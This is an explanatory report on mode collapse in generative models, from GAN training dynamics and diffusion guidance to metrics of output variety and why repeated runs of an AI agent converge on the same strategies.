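# Mode collapse in generative models, and why repeated runs of one model choose the same strategies

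## What is mode collapse, and when do repeated runs count as converging?

Mode collapse is a generative model's failure to produce the variety its makers wanted. A generative model is a program that learns from many examples, such as photographs or web pages, and then produces new items of the same kind. Engineers first saw the problem in image generators trained by setting two neural networks against each other. Some of these generators ended up drawing nearly the same picture every time. Most of the discussion today concerns large language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *PRISM* (2026) describes language models whose output has shrunk to a few familiar kinds of answer, so sampling again mostly produces more of the same.

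Companies now also use language models as agents, which work through a task in many steps by searching, running programs and reading the results. A hundred runs of the same agent on the same task often take the same approach, even though nobody prescribed it. Whether this is also mode collapse depends on how the term is defined.

### How one model gives different answers

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. This set of probabilities is called a distribution. Software then samples from the distribution, which means it draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Multiplying the token probabilities along a whole reply gives the probability of that reply, so the model also has a distribution over complete answers. A mode is a region of possible outputs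 with high probability. If someone asks for a joke, each well-known joke and its slight rewordings form a mode.

Users can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

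Temperature only rescales the probabilities a model has already given to each token. If one token has 99% and a single rival has the remaining 1%, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves the favourite with about 91%. A user can therefore change the temperature a lot and see little difference in the output. An undated commentary, *Generative AI mode collapse*, calls the setting useless in chatbots for this sort of reason, but that is an overstatement, because the rival's probability in this example rises from 1% to about 9%.

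The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which will continue almost any document in almost any manner. In post-training, developers train the base model further on examples, preferences and rewards to turn it into an assistant or an agent.

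After that the weights usually stay fixed. A run is one execution of the model on a task from a fresh start, with no memory of other executions. For a chatbot, a run may be a single reply. An agent's run is longer. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) describes an agent as a system that acts over several steps, often with memory, retrieved documents or tools. Whatever a tool returns goes into the text that the model reads next, so a single run may contain thousands of random draws, with text from outside the model in between.

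### Collapse is a comparison

A model shows mode collapse when its outputs are markedly less varied than those of the distribution its makers meant it to match. This reference distribution might be the answers that people give, the training data, or the outputs of the base model. Repetition alone does not amount to mode collapse. A model that tells the same coffee joke 90 times in 100 has probably collapsed, because the reference distribution would contain many different jokes. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France repeats itself about as much but has not collapsed, because the reference distribution would also contain little besides "Paris".

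*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) expresses the comparison as a ratio. It divides how often two independent answers from the model to the same prompt match by how often two from the reference do. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as it should be, above 1 means mode collapse, and below 1 means the model is too varied. For the capital of France, both rates are close to 100%, so the ratio is close to 1. For the coffee joke, at least 81% of the model's pairs match (0.9 times 0.9). If people spread their answers evenly over twenty jokes, 5% of their pairs would match, and the ratio would be above 16.

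The coffee joke is invented, and real cases are less extreme. In early 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke roughly a thousand times, using ten different wordings and a new conversation each time (*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, 2023). Just 25 distinct jokes accounted for about 90% of the 1,008 responses. The most common, about a scarecrow who wins an award for being outstanding in his field, came up 140 times, or 14%. This count shows concentration, meaning that a few outputs hold most of the probability. Calling it collapse also requires assuming that a thousand people would have told more than 25 different jokes, which is easy to accept.

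Some reference distributions need little justification. *SimpleStrat*, a project on making model output more diverse, opens with a model that chooses rock 99 times in 100 when playing rock paper scissors. A sensible player chooses each move a third of the time, because an opponent who notices a habit can beat it.

In other cases, whether answers count as too narrow depends on what they are compared with. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked models to name a US state and kept getting California and Texas. People write about California more than Wyoming, so a model that learned from their writing should name it more often. Comparing the answers with a uniform distribution over the fifty states would treat any preference for the big ones as a distortion, so the researchers instead used how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus. Even by that standard,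 the models' answers were too narrow when they were asked directly.

Collapse therefore depends on the task as well as the model. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small models, trained to follow instructions, against human survey answers, and three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the same four models had ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, where a ratio below 1 means that a model's programs varied more than people's.

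Narrowing is not always bad. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that models produce efficient code more often than their training data would suggest, which most users will welcome, but also that they express a narrower range of opinions than that data contains. The definition includes the words "meant to match" because a developer who wants good code does not intend the model to reproduce the bad code in its training data. Whether a model has collapsed is therefore partly a judgement about what the model is for.

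### Model collapse is something else

The similar term "model collapse" refers to the degradation of models that learn from text written by earlier models. Rare words and facts drop out first, and after enough generations the text can turn into nonsense. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) followed five separate lineages of models over ten generations. The lineages grew more alike as they degraded. A standard measure of the distance between their distributions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.042 to 0.019.

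Model collapse can thus lead to mode collapse, since the last model in the chain has lost much of the original variety. A model can also lose variety in post-training, even if it was never trained on machine-generated text.

Some researchers also use "mode collapse" for a fault within a single text. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* applies the term to a model that starts looping or grows more monotonous as it writes. This report uses the term only to describe a lack of variety across separate outputs.

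### Agreement in wording, in answer and in strategy

Two runs can use the same wording, give the same answer or follow the same strategy, and a match in one of these does not guarantee a match in the others.

The joke experiment shows how much the first two can differ. When Jentzsch and Kersting removed exact duplicates from their 1,008 jokes, 348 different texts remained. Stripping out opening phrases and formatting left 128. They then grouped versions of the same pun, such as the bicycle that falls over and the bicycle that can't stand up by itself, both because it is "two-tired", and arrived at the 25 common jokes. Counting distinct texts would have made the model's jokes seem much more varied than they were.

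A strategy is the general approach that a run takes, disregarding wording and small details. If one run proves a theorem by induction and another proves it by contradiction, they reach the same result with different strategies. Two runs that both speed up a slow program by storing earlier results share a strategy, even if their code is quite different. Repeating a failed approach in different words adds little. As *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) points out for mathematical proofs, trying many times only helps if the attempts follow different lines of reasoning.

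Strategy is harder to observe than wording because someone has to decide which details to ignore. For example, *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) recorded every action that agents took in a simulated environment and sorted the actions into a few types, such as moving, scanning and measuring. The strongest models scanned and measured in the first few steps and then mostly moved. Two runs that fit this pattern might take different routes, but it is reasonable to say that both used the same strategy of gathering information before moving.

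### Behavioural basins

A behavioural basin is a set of similar behaviours into which runs settle from many different starting points or early steps, much as rain that falls on different slopes of a valley ends up in the same river. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) gives a small example, in which two models each produced a chain of words from a starting word. Whatever the starting word was, both models arrived at "attitude" within one or two steps.

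Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found basins on a larger scale. They had two copies of the same model debate a controversial topic for 20 turns, and repeated this for 20 topics and several models. They turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. The debates began close together but drifted apart by model, and each model's final replies lay in their own region. When the researchers repeated some debates three times, the conversations returned to comparable regions. This is good evidence that basins exist in conversation, but it may not extend to agents that use tools, because their environment constrains them in ways a debating partner doesn't.

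Each run of a model can settle into a stable pattern without all the runs settling into the same one. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied groups of interacting agents that could spread out over many goals. The agents clustered in all 72 runs, but under some conditions one or two of the eight repeats clustered in a different place from the rest. Kaplanski fed a model its own output for 30 steps and compared pairs of runs that began identically and met no disturbance. About 35% of the pairs finished in different end-states, though any one run viewed alone might have suggested that the model had a single fixed habit.

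In machine learning, "basin" can also refer to a region of a network's possible weights. Researchers picture training as a descent through a landscape in which each point is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the loss, or error. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found wide regions of that landscape in which a model performs almost identically even after small random changes to its weights. Behavioural basins are different because they concern runs that share the same weights but may differ in everything else.

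### What makes runs differ

With the weights held constant, the most obvious source of variation is sampling. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove it, but some variation remains in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. On a busy server, that order depends on how many other users' requests the machine is processing at the time. When two tokens are nearly tied, the last digits can determine which one is chosen, and the texts differ from then on. In a Thinking Machines test described in tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies, which first diverged at around the 103rd token.

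Details of the prompt can also create agreement as easily as variety. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) reports that one example sentence in the model's instructions reappeared in more than 25 of 60 samples. Someone who saw only the samples might have attributed the repetition to the model rather than the prompt.

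When the model runs as an agent, tool results and timing can also make runs differ. A web search may return different pages in the morning and evening, and a server may respond to one run but time out on another. Each difference enters the text the model reads and changes the probabilities of everything that follows. Sometimes the difference grows until the runs have nothing in common, but it fades if the runs are in a strong behavioural basin, a pattern of behaviour they tend to return to despite such differences.

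### The question and the rival explanations

From here on, repeated runs converge when a large share of them, each starting fresh, end up with the same strategy. This definition applies whether or not the runs had contact with one another. Convergence is independent if the runs could not influence one another, while a run that adopts its strategy after seeing another run's work is copying.

The main question is why many separate runs of one AI agent so often choose the same strategy. There are five candidate explanations, and more than one may be true of the same case:

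- Mode collapse: the model has lost variety that it was meant to have, and the strategy is one of the few that remain.
- The strategy was already common in the training data, and the model reproduces it about as often as it should.
- The task and its environment left few workable options, so that almost any competent agent would have chosen the same one.
- One run found the strategy by chance, and other runs copied it.
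- One run found the strategy by chance during training, and the training rewarded it until it became the model's habit.

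## Why did early image generators collapse?

Mode collapse became notorious in generative adversarial networks, or GANs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training an image generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, and warned that the generator might lose its variety. Much of the research that followed examined whether the training objective or the training procedure caused the collapse.

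### How a generative adversarial network learns

The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, G(z). The discriminator, D, looks at one image, x, which may come from the training data or from the generator. It outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that the image is real. The two networks push the same quantity in opposite directions:

V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

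V is high when the discriminator tells real from fake, and low when it makes mistakes. Training repeats two steps:

1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjust the discriminator's weights to raise V.
2. Draw new random numbers, hold the discriminator fixed, and adjust the generator's weights to lower V.

This works in theory. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the best discriminator for a given generator outputs p/(p + g), where p is how common an image is in the data and g is how common it is among the generator's images. If the discriminator reached that optimum before every generator update, and training could change the generator's distribution freely, the generator would end up matching the data exactly and the discriminator would output 1/2 for every image. Real training meets neither condition. It adjusts the generator's weights rather than changing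 its distribution directly, and in the 2014 experiments the discriminator took only one step before each generator step.

### Why a few good images win

Suppose the training data are half cats and half dogs, and the generator draws both convincingly in equal numbers. A small fluctuation in training then makes the discriminator score dogs at 0.55 and cats at 0.45. The generator can now improve its average score by drawing fewer cats. If the discriminator never changed, the best possible generator would draw only the highest-scoring picture. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes each ordinary generator update as "a partial collapse towards a delta function", a distribution with all its probability on a single point.

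The score does not discourage repetition, because the hundredth copy of a dog image earns as much as the first. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the generator is rewarded separately for what it makes from each draw of random numbers, regardless of what it makes from the others. Reward training of language models often works the same way.

The discriminator reacts to overproduction, but only at its next update. If the generator draws only dogs, the formula above gives dogs a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, and cats a score of 1. The generator's best response is to switch entirely to cats, and the scores reverse after the discriminator's next update.

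Metz and colleagues saw this chase in a toy experiment with eight clusters of data arranged in a circle. An ordinary GAN moved from cluster to cluster and never gave significant probability to more than one at a time. They compare the chase to rock paper scissors, where each player's best reply to the last move can itself be beaten.

GANs rarely collapse onto a single image. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, they more often produce many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog.

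### Was the training goal to blame?

For a time, many researchers suspected the way GANs measure the gap between the generator's distribution and the data. The standard measure of such a gap is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

The result is zero when P and Q are identical. Otherwise it depends on the order of P and Q, because it averages over the outputs that P produces. KL(data‖model) is large when the model gives little probability to something common in the data, while KL(model‖data) is large when the model often produces something rare in the data.

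Fitting a single bell curve to data with two separate peaks shows the difference. Suppose the peaks are at −5 and 5, each with half the data and a standard deviation of 1. A single bell curve cannot match both peaks. The table compares two candidate curves, using natural logarithms.

| Bell curve | Centre | Standard deviation | KL(data‖model) | KL(model‖data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 3.7 |
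| Narrow | 5 | 1 | 24.3 | 0.69 |

Minimising KL(data‖model) selects the wide curve. It covers both peaks, but about 60% of its samples fall more than two units from the nearest peak, compared with only about 5% of the data. Minimising KL(model‖data) selects the narrow curve (or the matching curve at −5), whose samples all look realistic but miss half the data.

A GAN with an ideal discriminator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the data and the model from an equal mixture of the two. According to the tutorial, this divergence behaves somewhat more like KL(model‖data), which seemed to explain why GANs made sharp images and left out whole groups of them.

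The tutorial gives two reasons to doubt that KL(model‖data) explains the collapse. First, GANs trained to minimise approximations of KL(data‖model) also settled on a few modes. Second, even KL(model‖data) favours covering as many modes as the model can represent. The bell curve dropped a peak because it could represent only one, whereas GANs drop modes that they have the capacity to generate.

The tutorial instead attributes collapse to the training procedure. In theory, the generator should be trained to do well against a discriminator that has fully adapted to it. Alternating small updates can end up solving the opposite problem, in which the generator adapts fully to the current discriminator. The solution to that problem is a generator that always produces the same image.

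### Three remedies

To compare remedies, researchers built a dataset with a known number of modes. Each image combines three random handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, one each in the red, green and blue layers, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, from 000 to 999. A separate classifier identifies the digits in about 26,000 generated images, and the score is the number of combinations that appear at least once. A perfect generator would produce each combination about 26 times and almost certainly miss none. The score doesn't measure balance, because a combination that appears once counts as much as one that appears a thousand times.

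**Unrolled training** updates the generator based on how the discriminator will react. Before each update, the software simulates several future discriminator steps and calculates how changing the generator would alter them. It then adjusts the generator to do well against the simulated discriminator, and the real discriminator takes one ordinary step. A generator that drew only dogs would do badly because the simulated discriminator would already have lowered its scores for dogs.

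Metz and colleagues raised the average number of combinations covered from 30.6 to 327.2 by simulating ten steps, using a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size. They had chosen small networks because reasonably sized ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. Unrolling also helped on ordinary photographs. They searched each trained generator for its closest match to particular training images. The version with ten simulated steps came closest for 61% of the images, compared with less than 1% for the version with none. Samples from the different versions looked equally good, so a person browsing them would have missed the difference in variety. Each simulated step adds computing time.

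**The Wasserstein objective**, from *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the earth mover's distance. The paper noted that the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum whenever the real and generated distributions do not overlap, no matter how close they are, so it gives the generator no indication of which way to move. The earth mover's distance shrinks steadily as the distributions approach each other. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) explains it with piles of dirt. The distance between piles of 3, 2, 1 and 4 shovelfuls and piles of 1, 2, 4 and 3 is 5, because two shovelfuls have to move two places and one has to move one place.

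To estimate the Wasserstein distance, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a "critic", whose scores can be any number but cannot differ too sharply between similar images. They enforced this limit by keeping every weight in the critic between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Even a fully trained critic provides a useful gradient for improving the generator, so developers can train the critic much further before each generator update. They argued that training the critic to its optimum would make collapse impossible, because collapse comes from optimising the generator against a fixed discriminator.

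In their own experiments, they trained the critic for five steps per generator step and saw no sign of collapse on pictures of bedrooms. They judged the samples by eye, so this is weak evidence. When Lin and colleagues later ran a version of the method on the stacked digits, with small networks, it produced an average of only 314.3 combinations. The theoretical guarantee assumes an optimal critic, which practical training only approximates.

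*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) used **packing**, in which the discriminator sees several images at once, either all real or all generated, and classifies them together. If the training data were half cats and half dogs, half of all real pairs would contain one of each, while a generator that draws only dogs would never produce such a pair. The discriminator can therefore detect a lack of variety that no single image reveals. Packing adds little computation because only the discriminator's input layer grows, and a separate test on toy data suggested that the extra weights did not explain the gains. Packing also reduced near-duplicates among generated celebrity faces in a version of the birthday test, which looks for repeats in a batch.

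| Change to training | Networks | Combinations without it | Combinations with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling, 10 steps (Metz and colleagues) | Discriminator ¼ of generator's size | 30.6 | 327.2 |
| Unrolling, 10 steps (Metz and colleagues) | Discriminator ½ of generator's size | 628.0 | 817.4 |
| Packs of two (Lin and colleagues) | Standard | 78.9 | 1,000 |
| Packs of two (Lin and colleagues) | Discriminator ¼ of generator's size | 78.5 | 484.5 |
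| Packs of two (Lin and colleagues) | Discriminator ½ of generator's size | 487.7 | 840.7 |
| Packs of two, added to the Wasserstein objective (Lin and colleagues) | Small | 314.3 | 927.6 |

Packing looks more effective than unrolling here, but Lin and colleagues trained for five times as long as Metz and colleagues, and they copied the earlier results instead of rerunning the experiments. The baselines also vary widely. Doubling the relative size of the discriminator took an ordinary GAN from about 31 combinations to 628, a larger gain than unrolling gave in either setting. Collapse in these networks depended heavily on engineering details, which is hard to explain by the divergence alone.

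*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that judging images in isolation is a large part of the problem. It revived a method that scores each generated image relative to a real one. If the discriminator judges images separately, a generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between fake and real. Pairing effectively puts a boundary near every real image, so the generator can't ignore any group of them. On the stacked digits, with the same small network and stabilising penalties, the generator produced 693 of the 1,000 combinations when images were judged separately and all 1,000 when they were paired.

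### Diffusion models and the price of guidance

Most image generation has since moved to diffusion models. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls them the dominant approach for images, audio and video. Developers mix real images with random noise and train a network to recover the originals. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. Training uses no discriminator, and every training image contributes to the error, so a network that failed to learn cats would do badly on every cat photograph.

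Diffusion therefore avoids the trap that caught GANs, but developers give up some of the variety again when they generate images. Most use classifier-free guidance, which makes an image follow its prompt more closely. At each step the network computes two directions in which to change the image, one using the prompt and one ignoring it. The software combines them as

guided direction = γ × (direction with prompt) + (1 − γ) × (direction without prompt)

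When γ is 1, the generator uses only the direction with the prompt. Higher values exaggerate whatever the prompt changed. If the direction were 5 with the prompt and 3 without it, a γ of 3 would give 9.

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the effect as approximately sampling from a sharpened distribution, in which the probability that an image fits the prompt is counted several times. Suppose two kinds of dog picture are equally common, but one fits the prompt with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.4. Counting that probability once makes the first kind twice as likely as the second. Raising it to the fourth power makes the first kind 16 times as likely, so the second falls from a third of the images to about 6%. The images look sharper and match the prompt better, but the less typical ones largely disappear.

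Pfrommer and colleagues worked out the effect of guidance exactly for a simplified mathematical model. Guidance magnifies the features that distinguish the prompted images and concentrates the results around the image that the process produces when the starting noise is zero everywhere. They proved that this concentration has a limit, and found both effects in large pretrained image models, where the collapse was only partial.

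Current models can still be repetitive. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that two text-to-image models, SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 [schnell], produced surprisingly similar pictures when given the same prompt repeatedly. They recovered much more variety by optimising the starting noise of already trained models, so the models could make the missing images but rarely did under ordinary sampling.

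## How is variety measured, in outputs and in agent runs?

Most tests of generative models score one output at a time. Averaging these scores cannot reveal mode collapse, because a model that repeats one good answer a hundred times gets the same average as a model that gives a hundred different, equally good answers. To measure variety, researchers have to compare outputs with one another, and usually with a reference distribution.

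Few benchmarks measure variety. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 recent benchmark papers and found that over 90% evaluated only a single or best answer. Quality scores can hold steady or rise as variety falls. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), stories by two post-trained models beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but they were less varied. Sixteen stories from the base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while 16 from the post-trained models were as varied as 2.6. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case reported by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while output variety fell by a factor of 6.5.

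### Counting known modes

The mode count in the stacked-digit tests doesn't measure how evenly the generator produces the 1,000 combinations, so researchers often also report the KL divergence between the generator's distribution over those combinations and a uniform one.

The number of combinations a generator produces and its divergence from an even mix can rank generators differently. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, a generator called Adv. DSM produced all 1,000 combinations with a divergence of 1.49. WGAN-GP, a refinement of the Wasserstein method, missed 41 combinations but had a lower divergence, 0.73. Output with a divergence of D from an even mix of 1,000 combinations is as varied as 1,000/e^D equally common combinations. That gives about 225 for Adv. DSM and about 480 for WGAN-GP, so WGAN-GP's output was more varied even though it covered fewer combinations.

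Counting modes also requires a complete list of them, which nobody has for ordinary photographs or for an agent's possible strategies. And it misses repetition within a mode, such as when a generator draws every digit but always in the same handwriting. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, found that GANs can capture every labelled mode of a dataset and still be less varied than the data.

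### Precision and recall for images

Without a list of modes, researchers can still check how far the generated images overlap with real ones. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, split this into two scores. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that look realistic, and recall is the share of real images that the generator could have produced. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, calculate them as follows:

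1. Take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, and use an image classifier to turn each one into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists, so each image becomes a point with similar images nearby.
2. Draw a sphere around each real image that just reaches its third-nearest real neighbour, and do the same for the generated images.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one real image's sphere.
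4. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one generated image's sphere.

They tried this on StyleGAN, a GAN that draws faces. When they heavily restricted its random inputs, the faces looked excellent but had similar colours, poses and backgrounds, and precision was high while recall was low. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a popular single-number score, was much less informative, because it gave about the same score to a set of good faces with moderate variety and a highly varied set in which nearly every face was distorted.

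Recall depends on which images the generator can make, and hardly at all on how often it makes them. If a generator draws 99% dogs and 1% cats, a sample of 50,000 still contains 500 cats, and their spheres may cover most of the real cats. A single unusual generated image can also inflate recall, because its neighbours are far away and its sphere is so large that it may contain real images unlike anything the generator makes. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposed a measure called coverage, which avoids this problem by drawing spheres only around real images and counting how many contain a generated image.

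Coverage also has problems. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of metrics, including these, on more than a dozen simple cases with known answers. In one case, the generated data lost nine of ten modes. In another, a single wide blob covered two separate modes. Every metric failed many of the tests, and some didn't measure the basic property they were designed to measure. A low recall score is therefore a reason to look at the images, but only weak evidence of collapse by itself.

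### The birthday test

In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible dates. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the same arithmetic to estimate how many different images a generator can make. If a model chooses evenly among N outputs, a sample of s outputs contains a duplicate with probability of about

1 − e^(−s²/2N)

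This reaches 50% when N is about 0.72 times s². Arora and Zhang rounded up and took s² as the estimate.

Generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates. Software picks out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person decides whether any are near-duplicates. Repeating this with batches of different sizes shows how large a batch must be to contain a duplicate half the time. For one standard GAN trained on celebrity faces, that size was about 400 images, which implies at most about 160,000 distinct faces. The training set had more than 200,000 photographs. Another design needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million faces. For a third GAN, trained on small pictures of everyday objects, batches of just 50 car images were enough, which implies 2,500 distinct car images.

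The calculation assumes that the model chooses fairly evenly. Suppose a model produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other. A batch of 20 then contains a duplicate about 61% of the time, so the test suggests that the model can produce no more than 400 images, though the true number is unlimited. Arora and Zhang accept this but point out that such unevenness would itself be a failure of training. The test measures how often two random outputs match (1% of the time in this example) more than how many outputs are possible. *GAIT* (2019) turns this match rate into a direct estimate by dividing the total number of pairs by the number of matching pairs.

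The test also needs outputs that people can compare. Arora and Zhang could not get a clear result for an older type of generator because its faces were too blurry.

### Average similarity and the Vendi score

A common way to measure variety in text uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then average the distances between all pairs of lists. An average near 0 means that the outputs have nearly the same meaning.

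The average distance between pairs of outputs is quick to compute and needs no labels, but it barely changes once outputs are fairly varied. Suppose a model chooses evenly among k unrelated kinds of answer, with a distance of 1 between different kinds and 0 within a kind. The average distance is then 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two kinds and 0.75 for four. Going from 100 kinds to 200 raises it only from 0.99 to 0.995.

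The result also depends on which texts the embedding model places close together. Two proofs of the same theorem share much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may be close even if the methods differ. Measures based on wording can give the opposite result from embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues compared a base model's stories with those of one of its post-trained versions. The post-trained model's wording was more varied, with a measure of distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more similar, with average embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

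The Vendi score, introduced by Friedman and Dieng, turns pairwise similarities into an effective number of different items. It starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of outputs, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. Dividing the table by the number of outputs and calculating its eigenvalues, λ, gives a set of numbers that add up to 1. The score is

Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ log λ)

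When the outputs fall into completely separate groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the total, so four equal groups score 4. The score also handles partial similarity. Two outputs with similarity s give eigenvalues of (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so they count as two items if s is 0, one item if s is 1, and about 1.75 items if s is 0.5.

The Vendi score doesn't require a reference distribution, so it is easy to apply but cannot show collapse by itself. Random gibberish can score very high, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality. The user must also choose how to measure similarity, and some similarity measures require very large samples. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, calculated the score for up to 20,000 photographs. With one common similarity function, the score had nearly levelled off by 5,000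 photographs, but with another it was still rising at 20,000.

A version of the score that squares the eigenvalues and takes the reciprocal of their sum stabilised with fewer than 10,000 photographs under both functions. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) explains that versions of the score differ in how much weight they give to rare items. Squaring gives more weight to common items, which a modest sample can estimate well.

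### Counting answers that differ in meaning

NoveltyBench sorts answers into groups and counts the groups. Two answers belong in different groups if someone who had read one would probably benefit from reading the other. A story retold with new character names stays in the same group.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. To score a model, they ask it the same question ten times. The software compares each new answer with one random member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none match. The model's score for that question is the final number of groups.

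Like the count of digit combinations, this number does not reflect how evenly the outputs are spread. Ten answers split nine to one between two groups get the same score as ten split five to five. The score also tends to rise with the number of answers, so scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

A second score combines variety with quality. It is based on a hypothetical user who, after each answer, has an 80% chance of asking for another. Later answers therefore count for less, and an answer that repeats an earlier one counts for nothing. If every answer is rated 8 out of 10 for quality, ten different answers score 8, while ten versions of the same answer score about 1.8. The average quality is 8 in both cases.

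### Collision probability and the effective number of strategies

For agent runs, the most useful measure is simpler. Collision probability is the chance that two runs drawn at random use the same strategy. If strategy i has probability p_i, then

C = sum of p_i²

The effective number of strategies is 1/C, where C is the collision probability. Four equally common strategies have a collision probability of 0.25 and an effective number of 4. If one of the four is much more common than the others, the effective number falls towards 1.

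In practice, the probabilities are unknown and have to come from a sample. If N runs include n_i that used strategy i, the unbiased estimate of C is

estimated C = sum of n_i(n_i − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

This is the share of pairs of distinct runs that match. Skobelev and colleagues used the same formula to calculate how often survey respondents agree.

Suppose 20 runs of a coding agent try to speed up the same program. Twelve store earlier results (caching), five rewrite the main loop, two split the work between processors and one translates the program into a faster language. The estimated collision probability is (12 × 11 + 5 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (20 × 19) = 154/380, or about 0.41, and the effective number of strategies is 380/154, or about 2.5. The runs used four strategies, but their choices overlap as much as if the agent had been choosing evenly among two or three.

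Summing the squares of the observed shares instead gives 0.435, which is slightly too high because it also counts each run as a match with itself. For 20 runs with 20 different strategies, this method would give 0.05 even though no two runs used the same strategy.

With only 20 runs, the standard error of the 0.41 is roughly 0.1, so the true effective number could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 4.7. Twenty runs can also easily miss rare strategies. A strategy with probability p is absent from all 20 runs with probability (1 − p)^20, which is 5% when p is about 14%. A strategy that never appeared may therefore still have a probability of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. A hundred runs would reduce this limit to about 3%.

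Collision probability also does not show which strategy is most common. If one model uses caching in 90% of runs and another rewrites the loop in 90%, each has a high collision probability, but a run from one model rarely matches a run from the other.

### Comparing tool calls

Before sorting runs into strategies, researchers can compare the logs of what each agent did. Each step in a log records the tool the agent used, such as a calendar or an email search, and the arguments it supplied, such as a date or search terms. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compares these logs at three levels.

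**Tool sequence.** This measure counts the fewest tools that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one run's sequence into the other's. The similarity is 1 minus this count divided by the length of the longer sequence. If one run searches emails, looks up a contact and schedules a meeting, while another skips the contact lookup, the sequences differ by one deletion and their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

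**Arguments.** At each step, the score is the number of arguments that both runs share divided by the number of distinct arguments in either. Suppose two runs schedule a meeting with the same title, date and start time, but one sets it for 30 minutes and the other for an hour. They share three of the five distinct arguments, so the step scores 0.6.

**Final answer.** The replies either match exactly or they don't.

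In Yagubyan's tests, agreement between runs averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for tool arguments, but fewer than 5% of final answers matched. Comparing only the final text would therefore make the agents' behavior look much more varied than it was.

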